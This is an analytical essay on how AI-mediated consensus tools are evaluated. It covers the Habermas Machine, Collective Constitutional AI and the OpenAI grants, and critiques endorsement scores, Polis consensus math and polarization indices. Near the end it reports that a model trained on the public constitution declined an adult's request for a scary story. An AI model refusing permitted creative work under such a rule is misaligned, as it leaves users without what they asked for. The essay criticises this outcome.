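# Evaluating AI-mediated consensus tools beyond participant endorsement

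## The three projects and what an evaluation could measure

AI-mediated consensus tools are computer systems that help a group of people find a text, or a set of rules, that most of them can accept. Some write the text themselves. Others collect people's statements, count the votes and pick out the statements on which people with different views agree. Their developers hope to ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma: a democratic process can rarely include many people, give each of them an equal voice and let them think an issue through. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that large-scale voting is inclusive and equal but involves no deliberation. Carefully structured deliberation, however, is hard to extend to large groups.

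Between 2023 and 2024, three projects turned the idea into working methods. Google DeepMind built an automatic mediator called the Habermas Machine. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked with a nonprofit to train a model on rules that members of the public had proposed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid ten outside teams to try their own methods. All three projects produced evidence that people agreed with something, but they differed a good deal in what people agreed with and who had written it.

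### The Habermas Machine

The system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied whether software could act as a "caucus mediator", someone who meets each party in private and then proposes terms that all might accept. They ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform. A specialist organisation selected a further 200 to match the population, and this group took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions.

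Suppose a participant opposes lowering the voting age to 16, one of the study's questions. She has five minutes to write a short paragraph giving her opinion and, usually, her reasons. The other members of her group, which typically has five people, do the same, and nobody talks to anybody else. All the paragraphs go to a language model, a program that can write and summarise because it has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. The model drafts sixteen candidates for a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can all accept.

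A second program, the reward model, then estimates how much each person would agree with each draft. It was trained on earlier participants' rankings. The system treats these estimates as ballots, holds a simulated election among the sixteen drafts and keeps the winner. It repeats the procedure so that the group has several statements to compare. The drafts our participant sees are therefore ones that the reward model predicts her group will like.

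She rates how far she agrees with each statement and how good its argument is, then ranks the statements. She sees the statement with the best combined ranking and writes a critique of it, again in private. She might object that the draft treats the change as settled. The language model writes new statements from the opinions, the first winner and everyone's critiques, and she rates and ranks these too. Last, she chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The whole round takes about fifteen minutes. She also records her own position on the voting age before and after the full session, so the study records her view of the issue separately from her view of the statement.

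Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to see what became of people's opinions in the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The researchers placed every opinion and every group statement on a line between "yes" and "no" for the question being discussed. This shows which way a statement leans, but it doesn't directly show whether the particular point in our participant's critique survived.

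### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to give answers like those picked. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for Claude, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says the company turned to outsiders because developers have an outsized role in choosing such values. Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a grant-funded US nonprofit whose *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* lists both Anthropic and OpenAI among the nonprofit's partners.

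The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who already had some familiarity with generative AI and asked them to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups. Participants do not answer each other or argue. In a version modified for the project, they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The organisers seeded the site with 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127, of which 275 remained after moderation.

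The appendix to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lets readers follow a single rule from start to finish. Participants asked in one statement that the AI be accessible to people with disabilities, in another that it also be adaptable and flexible, and in a third that it be understanding. Other participants voted on these statements. The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand. The three disability statements became one, which the researchers recast as an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It is the fourteenth of 75 principles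 in the final constitution.

Little was lost in that case, but the editing was not always so neutral. Moderators expanded one submission, "Never sexually harass", into a full sentence about the AI and its users. The corresponding principle in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaces a flat ban on a kind of conduct with a comparison between two answers, based on how users would see them. Most voters might have accepted the change, but Huang and colleagues describe no stage at which participants approved the merged and reworded principles or tried the model.

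The researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public constitution or Anthropic's own, and compared them using standard tests and hired raters. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, and the researchers suggest that the accessibility principle may be the reason. This is a hint at most, because a model can avoid stereotypes about disabled people without being any easier for them to use. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of AI constitutions, noted that adherence to specific principles had still not been investigated.

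### The OpenAI grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by October. The results would not bind OpenAI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported on the ten winners in January 2024.

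The call let the teams choose their own measures. It suggested participant satisfaction and shifts in polarization, among other things, and invited applicants to invent new ones. It also listed a factor for judging applications: the influence of small groups on matters of significant concern to them. The call did not require every team to report any one measure, so there is no common score for comparing the ten projects.

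The projects also differed in how they turned contributions into results. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the Collective Dialogues project, in which participants wrote free-text answers to questions about AI assistants and voted on each other's answers. Software picked the answers that people across demographic groups agreed with, and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, turned them into policy clauses. The organisers chose among the clauses and revised them using comments from experts and a second sample of the public. A third sample, of 1,000 people, voted on the finished policy.

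Other projects worked with different material. Democratic Fine-Tuning used a chatbot that talked participants through scenarios and wrote "value cards" for them to review. Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to spread over statements to show how strongly they felt. OpenAI (2023) describes Deliberation at Scale as small-group conversations over AI-facilitated video calls, and Ubuntu-AI as a platform meant to return value to the Africans whose creative work helps to train models. A platform like Ubuntu-AI need not produce a group statement for people to endorse.

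The table sets out who wrote and who judged the text in the three processes traced above.

| Process and text | Who wrote the text | Who judged it | Did the finished product go back to the contributors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine: group statement | AI, from participants' opinions and critiques | The same small group | Yes, they rated and ranked the revised statements |
| Collective Constitutional AI: rules on Polis | Participants, with 21 seed statements and some rewording by the organisers | Participants | No, researchers merged and reworded the rules after the vote, and hired raters compared the models |
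| Collective Dialogues: policy guidelines | AI drafted the clauses, and the organisers edited them with expert and public comments | A new sample of 1,000 people | No, the final vote belonged to the new sample |

The Habermas Machine is fully open to the objection that it merely shows that people like what an AI writes for them, and Collective Dialogues is partly open to it. The objection does not apply to Collective Constitutional AI, where participants voted on sentences that people had written. The weak point there is the difference between those sentences and the ones used to train the model. A reservation about all three projects is that the people who designed the process also designed its evaluation.

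### Four properties

Endorsement is a participant's recorded approval of a statement, whether by rating, ranking or vote. It is easy to collect and turn into a percentage. An evaluation could also measure the representation of minority objections, durability, and reason quality. Representation of minority objections is whether objections from the smaller side of a question changed the result. Durability is whether approval, or a changed opinion, persists when participants are asked again later. Reason quality is how well people justify their positions and how consistently they connect the considerations they accept with the conclusions they draw.

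An invented example shows how much these can differ. Five people discuss the voting age through a mediator like the Habermas Machine. At the start, Ana, Ben and Dev favour lowering it to 16, while Chloe and Ewa are against. After one round of critiques, all five mark "agree" on this group statement: "The voting age should fall to 16 once schools teach every pupil about politics."

Ana agrees because she thinks that people who can work and pay tax should have a vote, and she is willing to accept the condition about schools to get it. Ben wrongly believes that every school already teaches politics, so he takes the statement as a call for immediate change. Dev has hardly thought about the matter and finds the statement well worded. Chloe still opposes a lower voting age but considers the statement a fair outcome of the discussion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may, like Chloe,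 endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even where the statement does not fully match their view. Ewa had objected in her critique that sixteen-year-olds who live at home will vote as their parents tell them. The revised draft did not mention her objection, and she gave in because she saw no point in holding out.

The approval score is five out of five, but it would be the same if the revision had answered Ewa's objection and won her over. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would need her critique and both drafts. Preferably, the evaluator would also have a third draft that the system wrote without seeing the critique, since the text might have changed anyway. Chloe and Ewa might not even change their votes on the voting age itself, so the group could still split three to two if asked again.

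A rating taken at the end of the session also can't show how long the approval will last. Dev could change his mind after the next newspaper article he reads, and Ewa could return to her old view by the evening, or both might stand by their answer for years. To find out, an evaluator has to ask them again, and the choice of question matters, because Ewa could remain opposed to votes at 16 and still be willing to live with the statement.

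The scale records the same mark for Ana, who can defend her answer, and Ben, whose answer rests on a mistake about schools. To detect this difference, evaluators would have to ask people why they hold their view, before and after, and check whether their explanations improved. If someone had corrected Ben, he might have withdrawn his approval, and the score would have dropped to four out of five even though the group's reasoning had improved.

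## How the Habermas Machine measured endorsement

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicting how people will rank them, and its developers judged it largely by how people then ranked and rated those statements. The meaning of the scores depends on how closely the predicted rankings match the actual rankings and ratings.

### From sixteen drafts to one statement

Both parts of the system are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The part that writes the sixteen drafts has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of the task. The examples came from 578 groups, 2,473 people in all, who had discussed 1,630 questions. Each example paired a group's opinions, and sometimes its critiques, with a group statement that participants had rated as high quality.

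The reward model is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters, and it learned from rankings. If an earlier participant had put statement A above B and B above C, the researchers broke this up into pairs: A over B, A over C, B over C. The model takes in one person's opinion and one draft and produces a number, the reward. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns scores into chances of winning:

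probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The reward therefore estimates how much this person will agree with this draft, and sorting the sixteen rewards gives her predicted ranking.

The last step is a vote by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Take the invented voting-age group again, and suppose that there are only three drafts: lower the age now, lower it once schools teach politics, or leave it at 18. The reward model predicts that Ana and Ben will rank them in that order and that Chloe and Ewa will rank them in the reverse order. Dev, it predicts, will put the schools draft first and immediate change second. The schools draft beats immediate change by three to two, because Dev, Chloe and Ewa prefer it. It also beats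 leaving the age alone by three to two, thanks to Ana, Ben and Dev. It wins although only one person puts it first. (Sometimes drafts beat one another in a circle. The method then compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest win.)

Now suppose Dev prefers the draft calling for immediate change. That draft then beats each of the others three to two and wins, even though Chloe and Ewa rank it last. Rankings record the order of people's preferences but not their strength, so three mild preferences can outvote two strong objections. However, near-copies of a draft don't split the vote under this method, which is useful when a single model has written all sixteen drafts.

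### The trained target and the reported score

The study's scores come from the real participants, who rank the selected drafts by how much they agree with them, then rate them for endorsement and quality. To rate endorsement, they answer "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To rate quality, they judge the argument regardless of their own opinion on the issue.

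The researchers trained the reward model to predict how people would rank statements by agreement, and their main results are rankings and ratings of agreement, which measure almost the same thing. The quality rating isn't independent of the training either. The researchers used it to select the statements that the drafting model learned to imitate, and they trained the reward model, as a secondary task, to predict whether people would rate a statement's quality as high or low.

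This training seems to explain much of the high endorsement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 essay by several of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement, based on tests that removed parts of the system. The small reward model also did better than a much larger and newer general-purpose model, mainly because it had learned from people's rankings on the same task.

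The overlap doesn't make the results circular, because the people in the evaluation were new to the system. A system that can predict the approval of people it has no data on has learned something about what people approve of. The researchers also registered their main analyses in advance and kept twelve topics out of the training to check that the system could handle unfamiliar questions.

Because of the overlap, high endorsement is not a second, independent sign that the statements are good. If people favour longer texts, or wording vague enough for everyone to find their own view in it, training will push the drafts in that direction and the endorsement score will rise. Ben's mistaken approval would count as much as Ana's in the training data.

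### The contest with human mediators

To find out whether the task was hard, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six, with 439 participants in all, and randomly chose one mediator per group. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best, so they had the same goal as the machine. The bonuses could raise their base pay by roughly half. In each of four rounds, the other members compared one statement by their mediator with one by the machine.

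Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. These are percentages of comparisons, not people, so *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) is slightly wrong to report that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements. A statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same people gave a 57.5% probability of preferring the machine's statement, with a range of 53.5% to 61.4%, which is a reliable but modest lead.

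The ratings also favored the machine's statements, somewhat more for quality of argument (odds ratio 1.54) than for endorsement (1.36). An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statements as for the human ones. For example, if half of the ratings for the human statements were "agree" or better, about 58% of the ratings for the machine's statements would be. The same calculation for quality gives about 61%.

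Some of this lead may come from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, although the researchers had used several pilot tests to find ways to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. When the researchers controlled for length statistically, the machine stayed ahead on the endorsement question. They report this only for the endorsement ratings, so it is less clear how far the 56%, which comes from the rankings, would fall with the same control.

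The experiment also had no critique phase for the human mediators, who wrote one statement and never learned what their group thought was wrong with it. The result therefore compares first drafts and does not show how a person would have done with the chance to revise that the machine normally has.

Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that the system "outperforms human mediators on key dimensions", but in the discussion they describe these mediators more carefully as incentivised and nonprofessional. A professional mediator would usually meet the parties and ask them questions, which nobody in this experiment could do. The fair conclusion is that the machine wrote slightly more agreeable first drafts than trained amateurs did. This may be enough for its purpose. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on "superhuman" mediation. The machine needed seconds to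 write a statement, while the mediators needed several minutes.

### What outside raters noticed

Participants had a stake in the statements because the statements were about their own opinions, so the researchers also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements on nine dimensions. These judgments deserve particular attention because the system was not trained to optimize them.

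The outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human ones. They thought these captured the majority's perspective better, and were less likely to think they gave the writer's personal opinion. There was no statistically significant difference in whether raters thought the statements were a fair summary of the opinions, included the minority view or were polarising.

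The article's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which external judges rated the machine higher. But the most natural measure of fairness in the experiment is the question about a fair summary, and the machine had no significant lead there. The article may be referring to the finding about the writer's personal opinion. The 2026 essay calls the same advantage "more impartial", which fits that finding better. This kind of impartiality is worth having, but a text can be free of its writer's opinions and still leave out what two of the five members care about most.

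The strength of the evidence also varies between dimensions. The probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was about 0.001 for clarity and informativeness, and between 0.02 and 0.04 for logic, the majority's perspective and the writer's opinion. Testing nine dimensions will occasionally produce results like these last three by chance. A strict correction would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the result for clarity and informativeness would pass. The null results also need care, because a sample of 155 raters can miss a small difference in fairness in either direction.

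Overall, the raters' judgments support the view that the machine writes well, but not that it represents a group more fairly than a person does. Part of the reason participants endorsed its statements more may be that clear text is easier to agree with.

### Is agreement the right thing to measure?

Some critics think the machine aims at the wrong goal, so even a perfect measure of agreement would not satisfy them. In the 2025 paper *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their position, but they don't have to reach it. Habermas has even called consensus "unattainable". On this view, a discussion can end in open disagreement and still strengthen democracy, because people have tested one another's claims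 in public.

Two features of the machine fit poorly with this. It always returns a statement, so a session cannot end with a finding that the positions are irreconcilable. Its participants also never talk to each other, so Ana never has to respond to Ewa's objection about parents. Palomo Hernández concludes that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should give people a chance to work out what their preferences ought to be.

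Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also from 2025, is friendlier and accepts that AI can benefit deliberation. But Volpe questions the nature of the agreement that a consensus generator produces, its moral inclusivity and its implicit idea of rationality. Zaghouani concludes from such critiques that endorsement alone is not enough, and that participants should also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

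Parts of the objection go too far. A machine that always returns a statement can still visibly fail, because participants can mark "strongly disagree". Palomo Hernández also calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it picks the text with the highest total expected agreement, but bases this description on a 2022 predecessor. The later version counts rankings, and the winner of such a vote need not be the text with the most total agreement, as the example with Dev showed. As for the worry that the machine closes a debate, the 2026 essay treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can refine or reject.

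The main reply from Tessler and colleagues relies on approval like Chloe's. They argue that a statement need not express a single view, and that endorsing it can reflect a form of "settled disagreement". If so, the machine doesn't require the kind of consensus that its critics reject.

But this reply doesn't fit the question's wording well. "Do you personally agree with this statement?" asks whether the respondent holds the view in the text. Chloe still opposes a lower voting age, so if she takes the question literally, she should answer "disagree". If she answers "agree" anyway, her answer means something different from Ana's, but the score adds the two together.

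The reply works better for a statement that describes a division. Suppose the text had been: "Most of us would lower the voting age, but two of us think that sixteen-year-olds depend too much on their parents." Ana and Chloe could both personally agree with that as an accurate report while disagreeing about the voting age. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* distinguishes such statements from statements of shared belief, which begin with something like "We believe", and gives the 2024 study as its example of shared belief. This classification makes it harder to interpret the study's scores as approval of a settled disagreement.

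Answers to another question also suggest that many participants took the scale literally. When asked at the end of each round which text best expressed their current perspective, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. According to the essay, participants also almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, which counts against the idea that many people gave in as Ewa did. They reported this straight after the session and could have missed subtler kinds of pressure, but their reports are the best evidence available on the point.

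Most endorsements in the study therefore probably reflect some degree of personal agreement, which is a stronger result than the reply claims. It also means nobody has measured how often people accept a statement they disagree with. To find out, researchers could ask participants separately whether the text describes the group accurately and whether they could accept it as the basis for a decision.

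In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. He suspects that the machine may find a compromise in wording while the underlying tensions remain. In their essay, the researchers concede that private mediation leaves little room for building trust and empathy, but they argue that whether people need these to accept a proposal in the long run is an empirical question. Endorsement scores can't answer that question, because participants rate a text and not each other.

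### Larger groups and absent participants

All of these results come from groups of about five. The researchers hope to work with much larger groups, since a modern language model can process a thousand opinions at once, but they warn in the 2026 essay that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". A thousand people would find several things to reject in a promise to lower the voting age in 2030 and provide two hours of politics lessons a week, so it would score lower than a promise to take young people's voices seriously, which gives them almost nothing to reject. The outside raters found the machine's statements informative, but they were judging texts written for small groups.

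The essay suggests splitting a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check. But the statements might still be bland, because the system would select for predicted agreement at every level and could drop contested details each time.

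*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. One of its developers, Michiel Bakker, also helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions without involving her at the time, write an opinion in her name, propose a group statement and rank all the proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. Habermolt treats the agents' rankings as the vote, whereas in the Habermas Machine people check the result of the simulated vote by giving their own rankings.

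Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two AI models scored each statement. To score representativeness, the models read each agent's notes and opinion and decided whether the statement suited that agent better than a baseline text, which a language model had written in one go. They rated actionability on a scale where 1 is pure principle, 2 is a direction without specifics and 5 is a drafted policy. The table shows the scores for the site's own method, the baseline and a text that a language model wrote in one go when told to be specific.

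| Method | Representativeness, GPT judge | Representativeness, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking by agents | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One draft, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One draft, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that representativeness and specificity trade off, because a text close to everyone's views has to stay with what they share, which makes it generic. Habermolt's winning statements fit the warning about blandness, with scores around "a direction without specifics". But the evidence for a steep trade-off depends on which model judges the texts. The GPT model rated the specific text far less representative than the baseline, while the Claude model rated it far more representative than the baseline and almost level with Habermolt's winner. With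 only ten discussions and no human judges, the comparison can't show whether people would reject a more specific text.

The agents' rankings may also not represent their users well. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average embedding similarities of 0.745 and 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the language model's habits partly replaced the users' views.

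Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site emails them every week with an action to review. Yet of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but they may equally well never have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they endorsed what their agents submitted.

### When people prefer a process that does not bring them closer

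Developers' focus on measuring approval would matter less if approval always moved with the result of a discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured the two separately. Their 879 participants met in groups of three to divide a real budget of $7,200 among charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately split the money between three charities, chatted by text for five minutes and privately split it again. The researchers measured consensus by how closely the three members' splits matched. Groups with more consensus had more influence on the final payout.

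The larger of two experiments involved 225 groups. Each had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion and one with an AI that stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons. Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, but neither AI significantly improved consensus. One explanation is that consensus had little room to improve. In the first round, the typical group reached 91 out of 100 after its discussion, and all groups had an incentive to agree with or without an AI.

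Participants' impressions also differed from the chat records. Many who preferred a facilitator said that it had made the discussion more inclusive, so Parisi and colleagues checked how unequally the three members took turns. The variance in their number of turns was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising AI and 2.14 with the other AI, which means that participation was about equally uneven in all three conditions. People might still have felt more included because the AI acknowledged what they wrote, and that has some value.

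The facilitators changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less of the budget in rounds with the summarising AI, and 5.5 points less with the other AI facilitator, than in rounds without AI. After reading the chats, the researchers suggest this may have happened because the facilitators often repeated the splits that people had proposed, which could turn one person's unusual suggestion into a reference point for everyone. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the explanation especially needs further testing.

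The experiment is not a direct test of the Habermas Machine, because its AIs took part in a live chat and wrote no group statement, and participants said which process they preferred rather than whether they agreed with a text. But it shows that people can prefer an AI-assisted process that shifts their group's decision without bringing the group closer to agreement. Asking participants about the facilitator could not have revealed that shift, because no group could see how it would have divided the same money without one.

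## How Collective Constitutional AI scored agreement between groups

Collective Constitutional AI ranked statements by group-aware consensus, so a rule needed support in every opinion group. Under a plain majority vote, the larger group could have chosen all the rules. How much this ranking protected the smaller group depends on how the software formed the groups and where the researchers set the cutoff for including a statement.

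### Who voted, and on what

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. Participants had to report that they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the last month and had read news about it in the last four months. Huang and colleagues added these conditions because pilot studies without them had attracted confused and off-topic submissions. They assumed the conditions would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently discussed it and read about it, so the participants are better described as Americans who were already following AI.

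The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone and kept 275 of 1,127 statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests it thought a constitution could not fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity. Rejecting about three-quarters of submissions is high even for Polis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that, in those it could classify, organisers had rejected a little under half of submissions.

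Huang and colleagues report that participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. However, with 1,002 participants, the average is about 38. The published figure may be the average per statement, since 38,252 votes divided by 1,127 statements is about 34. Or it may come from the raw data, which included some participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores.

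With either average, most people never voted on most statements. Thirty-eight votes is about 14% of the 275 statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a common problem with such voting data, because it leaves most participants' views on most statements unknown.

### Forming the groups and computing the score

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Where a participant did not vote on a statement, the software fills in the statement's average vote (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike lie close together, and looks for clusters of people. It tries every number of clusters from two to five and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly, which was two in the Anthropic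 exercise.

Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, so the fact that it found two here is not evidence that the participants were divided. About 75% of the conversations in Gelauff's collection ended with two groups. The number of groups is also somewhat unstable. Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, and when Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, he got the same number of groups in only 70 of 112 conversations.

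Once the groups exist, the score is a simple product:

group-aware consensus = estimated probability of "agree" in group 1 × the same in group 2 × … and so on for every group

Small and colleagues estimate each probability as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), which gives one half when nobody has voted. "Pass" votes count in the total, so a pass lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. The added 1 and 2 also put rarely seen statements at a disadvantage. With 90% approval in both groups, a statement scores 0.80 if a hundred people in each group have voted on it, but only 0.69 if ten have. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so the statement with ten votes per group would have been excluded despite having the same approval rate.

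The examples in the table leave this adjustment out.

| Approval in each opinion group | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% and 70% | 0.68 | Fails |
| 90% and 90% | 0.81 | Passes |
| 100% of a group of 900, 0% of a group of 100 | 0 | Fails |
| 90% in each of three groups | 0.73 | Passes |
| 90% in each of five groups | 0.59 | Fails |

Suppose that 900 people approve of a rule and 100 reject it. If the 100 objectors form their own opinion group, the score is zero. If they are spread evenly over two groups, the score is 0.81 and the rule passes. The grouping depends on whether the objectors also vote alike on other matters. People who use screen readers, for example, might all object to one rule about how a chatbot presents its answers but otherwise vote like everyone else. The software would probably spread them over both groups, so their shared objection would get no extra weight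 in the score.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is about right when objectors are scattered, but too harsh when they form a recognisable group, because a rule needed approval from at least 72.3% of each group to pass.

For popular statements, though, disagreement between the groups has little effect on the score. If two groups are of equal size, the score equals the square of their average approval minus the square of half the gap between them. The rule with 97% and 70% approval has an average of 83.5%, which squared gives 0.697, and the gap of 27 percentage points lowers the score by only 0.018. The rule would have failed even if both groups had approved of it at 83.5%. The formula gives every group the same weight, so it protects people more when their group is small. If all 900 people in one group approve and 60 of 100 in another do,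 overall approval is 96%, but the score is 0.60.

The score also falls as the number of groups rises, so the same score can reflect different levels of support in different conversations. The average in this exercise was 0.64. With two groups, this corresponds to 80% approval in each, but with five it would require more than 91%. This matters less within one conversation, because the researchers selected the highest-scoring statements and extra groups would have lowered the cut-off too. However, a new grouping that brought scattered objectors together could change the selection.

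### The cut-off and the statements that failed

The 0.723 threshold is the score of the last statement the researchers needed to reach 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They did not choose it as a standard of sufficient agreement. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density because they knew the training method worked with the existing one. Huang and colleagues say there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

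Many statements scored close to the 0.723 cutoff. The median score was 0.70. Two equally favourable groups would produce that score with just under 84% approval each and would reach the cutoff with about 85%, a little more than one percentage point higher. Surviving statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equally active. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about eight points in either direction, so which statements narrowly passed or failed was partly luck.

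The appendix gives six examples of failed statements. Four had low overall agreement: that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, should not give advice, should be an ordained minister, and should have emotion. The other two failed because the opinion groups disagreed. One prioritized the common good over individual preferences or rights, and the other prioritized personal responsibility and liberty over collective welfare.

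The researchers had written both of these conflicting statements themselves, as two of the 21 seeds. They had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, historical injustices, marginalised communities and support for democracy. Only one of these eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close equivalent in the finished constitution. Nine of the other thirteen clearly have one, including the rules against torture and threats.

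The constitution therefore mostly does not address the questions that the researchers expected to divide people, which is reasonable for a method that looks for common ground. But Huang and colleagues also suggest that the lack of polarization makes subgroups less likely to feel poorly represented and reject the principles. A subgroup could also feel poorly represented because the constitution leaves out the issue it cares about most.

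### Why polarization looked low

To measure how divided the participants were, Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index for each statement:

polarization index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, whether everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 87.5% in favour and 12.5% against. Multiplying the index by the share of votes that were not passes gives a median of 0.23. From these figures and the consensus scores, the researchers conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and that public participation could "transcend partisan divides".

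But agreement is normal on Polis, whatever the subject. In Gelauff's collection, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. The order in which the software shows statements may contribute to this, because its formula favours those that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with only "agree" votes has 121 times the weight of one with only "disagree" votes, other things being equal. If most of the 30 statements that participants had to vote on first were easy to agree with, people may have written their own in the same style. Gelauff raises this possibility but can't confirm it from his data. He did find that 29% of votes on organisers' opening statements were against them, compared with 17% for participants' statements.

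The wording of the rules matters at least as much. One rule asks for the response that is "most respectful", which hardly anyone would vote against. But suppose a user asks a chatbot about putting all her savings into a friend's restaurant. One voter thinks respect calls for a blunt warning, and another thinks it means leaving the choice to her. Both click "agree" on the rule, so the index records no conflict between them. Their disagreement would appear only if they had to choose between two answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest showing future participants examples of what a model does.

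The public constitution includes a preference for the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked the model trained on it for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The people who supported this rule may have wanted a chatbot that does not frighten its users, but it is much less clear that they wanted to stop adults from getting a horror story they had asked for.

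A low index can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement. It also combines several things into one number. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) uses a separate index for each quality in its title and applies all three to Polis data. This makes it easier to distinguish a crowd split into two camps from one with many different opinions.

### What happened after the vote

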